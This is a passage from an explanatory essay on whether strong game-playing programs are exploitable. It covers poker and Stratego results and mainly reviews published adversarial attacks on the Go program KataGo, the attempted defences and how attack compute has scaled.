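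Their benchmark measures how other programs do against theirs, so it can't test this claim. It also isn't designed to measure the other programs' exploitability, since an equilibrium player doesn't punish an opponent for bluffing somewhat too often or too rarely. Provost and colleagues acknowledge this and say their program would have to adapt to its opponents to punish such mistakes. They think the language models they tested are probably highly exploitable, but the best of these lost only 160 mbb/g, less than Slumbot had.

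In Stratego, two players move armies of pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, the first program to play Stratego at a superhuman level. Ataraxos beat the most successful human player by a large margin, using orders of magnitude less computation and data than earlier efforts. So even playing strength doesn't depend on compute alone, and a win over one human shows little about how well a trained exploiter could do against Ataraxos.

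*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) measured exploitability for a slightly modified form of Ataraxos's search method and three other methods, in games small enough for an exact calculation. Each method started from a strategy trained in advance and improved it at every decision point. One of them protects against exploitation by letting the simulated opponent leave the part of the game being solved and take a guaranteed amount instead. In Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em, this method seemed to make starting strategies that were already strong slightly more exploitable, even with extra time. This is probably because the search relies on noisy estimates and random samples, which can do more harm than good when a strategy has few errors left to fix. More computation during play is therefore not guaranteed to reduce exploitability.

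### The attack on KataGo

The strongest evidence against the inference comes from Go. Players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and capture a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a Go program, uses a neural network to select candidate moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a tree search to examine possible continuations. The number of search steps per move, called *visits*, measures how much computation KataGo uses during play.

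Wang and colleagues trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run its network on any position but couldn't read its weights. Their training method was similar to KataGo's, with two main changes. Each opponent learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the opponent improved. This gave the opponent some wins to learn from, which ABR lacked in chess.

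Their first attacker needed 20 GPU-days of training, 0.13% of KataGo's, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules favoured the attacker. The group then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

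A new attacker, trained against the patched KataGo, found a flaw that doesn't depend on the scoring rules. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture. The attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train, 14% of KataGo's total by the researchers' estimate. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which is clearly superhuman.

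The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness that two other superhuman programs share. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

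More search reduced KataGo's losses, but slowly. The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout. Its win rate fell from 97% against 4,096 visits to 82% against a million and 72% against ten million, with 50 games at each of the two higher settings. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved network. The retrained attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000, still by capturing rings.

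Tom Tseng and colleagues continued this work in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. They attacked KataGo's network from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much training on ring positions as the one from May. One attacker won 91% of games against 512 visits with a different trick. It gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating the board stops it from recapturing. Training this attacker took 6% as much compute as training KataGo, but it won less often when KataGo searched more. A ring attacker won 65% of games against 4,096 visits and 27% against 65,536.

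KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training games. The group then trained another ring attacker against the network from May 2024. This attacker used larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits and 56% when it searched with 65,536. If each doubling of search kept reducing the attacker's odds of winning by the same factor, KataGo would need about six million times more search than 65,536 visits to bring the attacker's win rate down to 1%. This is a very rough guess because it relies on only two data points.

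As a second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a copy of the 2022 KataGo network against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defensive round, 18% of the training games were against the attacker. With at least 16 visits, the defended network usually beat the attacker it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. But the final attacker won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits, and 42% at 65,536. The group also reports a 90% win rate for the final attacker, presumably against less search. This attacker's total training compute was 26% of the defender's, if the defender's total includes the compute used to train the earlier attackers. Counting only the network's own training, the share would be between 26% and 34%.

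The third defence used a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from neighbouring points. Its developer suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly, entirely by self-play. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of the best humans. A ring attacker still won 78% of games against it when it used 65,536 visits, so the convolutional design can't be the only cause of the weakness.

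The latest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. The results don't show whether its 2026 networks have the same weakness.

### How the cost of an attack has changed

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring a program's robustness by the least compute needed to train an opponent that beats it a given share of the time, using no more search per move than the program does. For a 50% win rate, this is at most the compute used to train the program itself, because a copy would win half its games against the original. An experiment can only set an upper limit on the measure, because someone may later find an attack that takes less compute to train.

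The table compares ring attacks on four networks from KataGo's main training run. The training figures are in GPU-days and come from Tseng and colleagues. They estimate KataGo's training compute higher than Wang and colleagues did, so the original attack's share of that compute is 10% instead of 14%. The added compute is what was spent after the attacker's starting point, which in the last two rows is the May 2023 attacker.

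| KataGo network | Its training | Attacker's total | Added for this attack | Total as share of KataGo's | Wins against 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 21,681 | 2,223 | 2,223 | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | 25,888 | 3,378 | 1,155 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,476 | 1,098 | 13% | 65% |
| May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 | 293 | 9% | 75% |

Between the first and last rows, KataGo's training compute rose by 91% and the attacker's total compute by 65%. The later attacker won less often, so an equally successful one would have needed more compute. These figures suggest that the compute needed for an attack has risen roughly in proportion to KataGo's training compute, or a little more slowly. If that continued, training KataGo with a hundred times more compute would raise the compute needed for an attack about a hundredfold. This would stop attackers with a fixed amount of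 compute, but not those whose compute grew as fast as the developer's.

However, a new attack can build on an existing attacker. The May 2024 attack needed 293 GPU-days beyond an existing attacker, or 0.7% of KataGo's training compute. It started from the same attacker as the December 2023 attack, took about a quarter as much additional compute, and won more often against a network with more training. The difference probably reflects the attackers' methods more than KataGo, since the group increased the difficulty in larger steps during the 2024 attack. Such variation is large enough to hide any trend in four data points. Repeating an attack also takes almost no resources once a human has learned it.

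These networks also differ in more than the amount of self-play. The later ones trained on ring positions, and the last two use a newer network design. A cleaner test would use the same attack method, with the same budget, against networks that differed only in how long they had trained.

In the arms race, by contrast, the compute needed for an attack that worked against high search grew much faster than the defender's training compute. The defender's compute rose 31%, from 21,681 to 28,296 GPU-days, while the final attacker used a total of 7,337 GPU-days, more than three times as much as the original attack. Attacks that used less compute still worked when the defender searched less. A new attacker trained from an early checkpoint, with 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits.

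More search by the defender during play also increases the compute an attacker needs. That new attacker needed slightly more than four times as much compute to reach a similar success rate against 1,024 visits as against 256, mainly because it trains by playing against the defender, so its training compute includes the defender's search as well as its own.

### Whether much more adversarial training would work

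Wang and colleagues interpret their results optimistically. Retraining their attacker against the May 2023 network took more compute for each percentage point of win rate than the original attack had. They think it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, KataGo could become "computationally infeasible to exploit". Only a fraction of a percent of KataGo's training games began from ring positions, so that share could be raised substantially. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, so faster ways of finding attacks would let a defender train against far more of them.

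The later experiments weaken this argument without refuting it. After more than twice as much training on rings, KataGo still lost to new attackers, which won more often than the one from May 2023. In the arms race, a much larger share of games was against attackers, but the defended network still failed against a slightly different ring. The rings all look much alike to a human, and the defence is always to capture the small group inside before the opponent captures the ring. The network seems to have learned separate responses to particular shapes instead of this general rule. If so, how much training it needs depends on how many shapes there are, which nobody knows.

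A tester in this arms race could easily have declared success too soon. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, when it was winning only 4% at 4,096 visits. Another, which started from the original ring attacker, won 91% at 512 visits and also failed at high visit counts. Had the group trained only these two, the defended network would have looked safe with enough search, but the attacker from the ninth round won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

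Tseng and colleagues still think a fully robust Go program may be possible and suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks. They also mention methods designed to find equilibria, such as PSRO and the one used for Stratego, which might discover strategies like the ring attack on their own and train against them.

### Why these failures don't refute the result for limit hold'em

Unlike KataGo's training, CFR+ updates every decision point in every iteration, so it would find a winning trap even if neither player had ever set it.

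KataGo learns from the positions that come up in its own games, plus the few that its developer adds. Its network learns to imitate the moves the search chooses and to predict who will win. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe for both sides' play, neither side is likely to attack it. The games then contain few captured rings, so predicting that rings are safe fits the training data well. Search could in principle discover the capture, but the same network guides the search and tends to steer it away from moves it rates as poor.

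KataGo also doesn't minimise regret. It trains on a sliding window of recent games, which covers a shrinking share of the total as training goes on. So neither the proofs that idealised self-play reaches an equilibrium nor the guarantees for CFR+ apply to it.

The attacks on KataGo show that a very strong program can still be easy to exploit, but they don't show what CFR+ would do in Go if anyone had the storage to run it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, since a program has little incentive to explore when its opponent has the same blind spots. But the network in their arms race trained against opponents that attacked its rings, and it still failed on new shapes, so poor generalisation must be part of the problem too. CFR+ stores its strategy in a table, which doesn't generalise at all. This worked in limit hold'em only because CFR+ visited every decision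 point.
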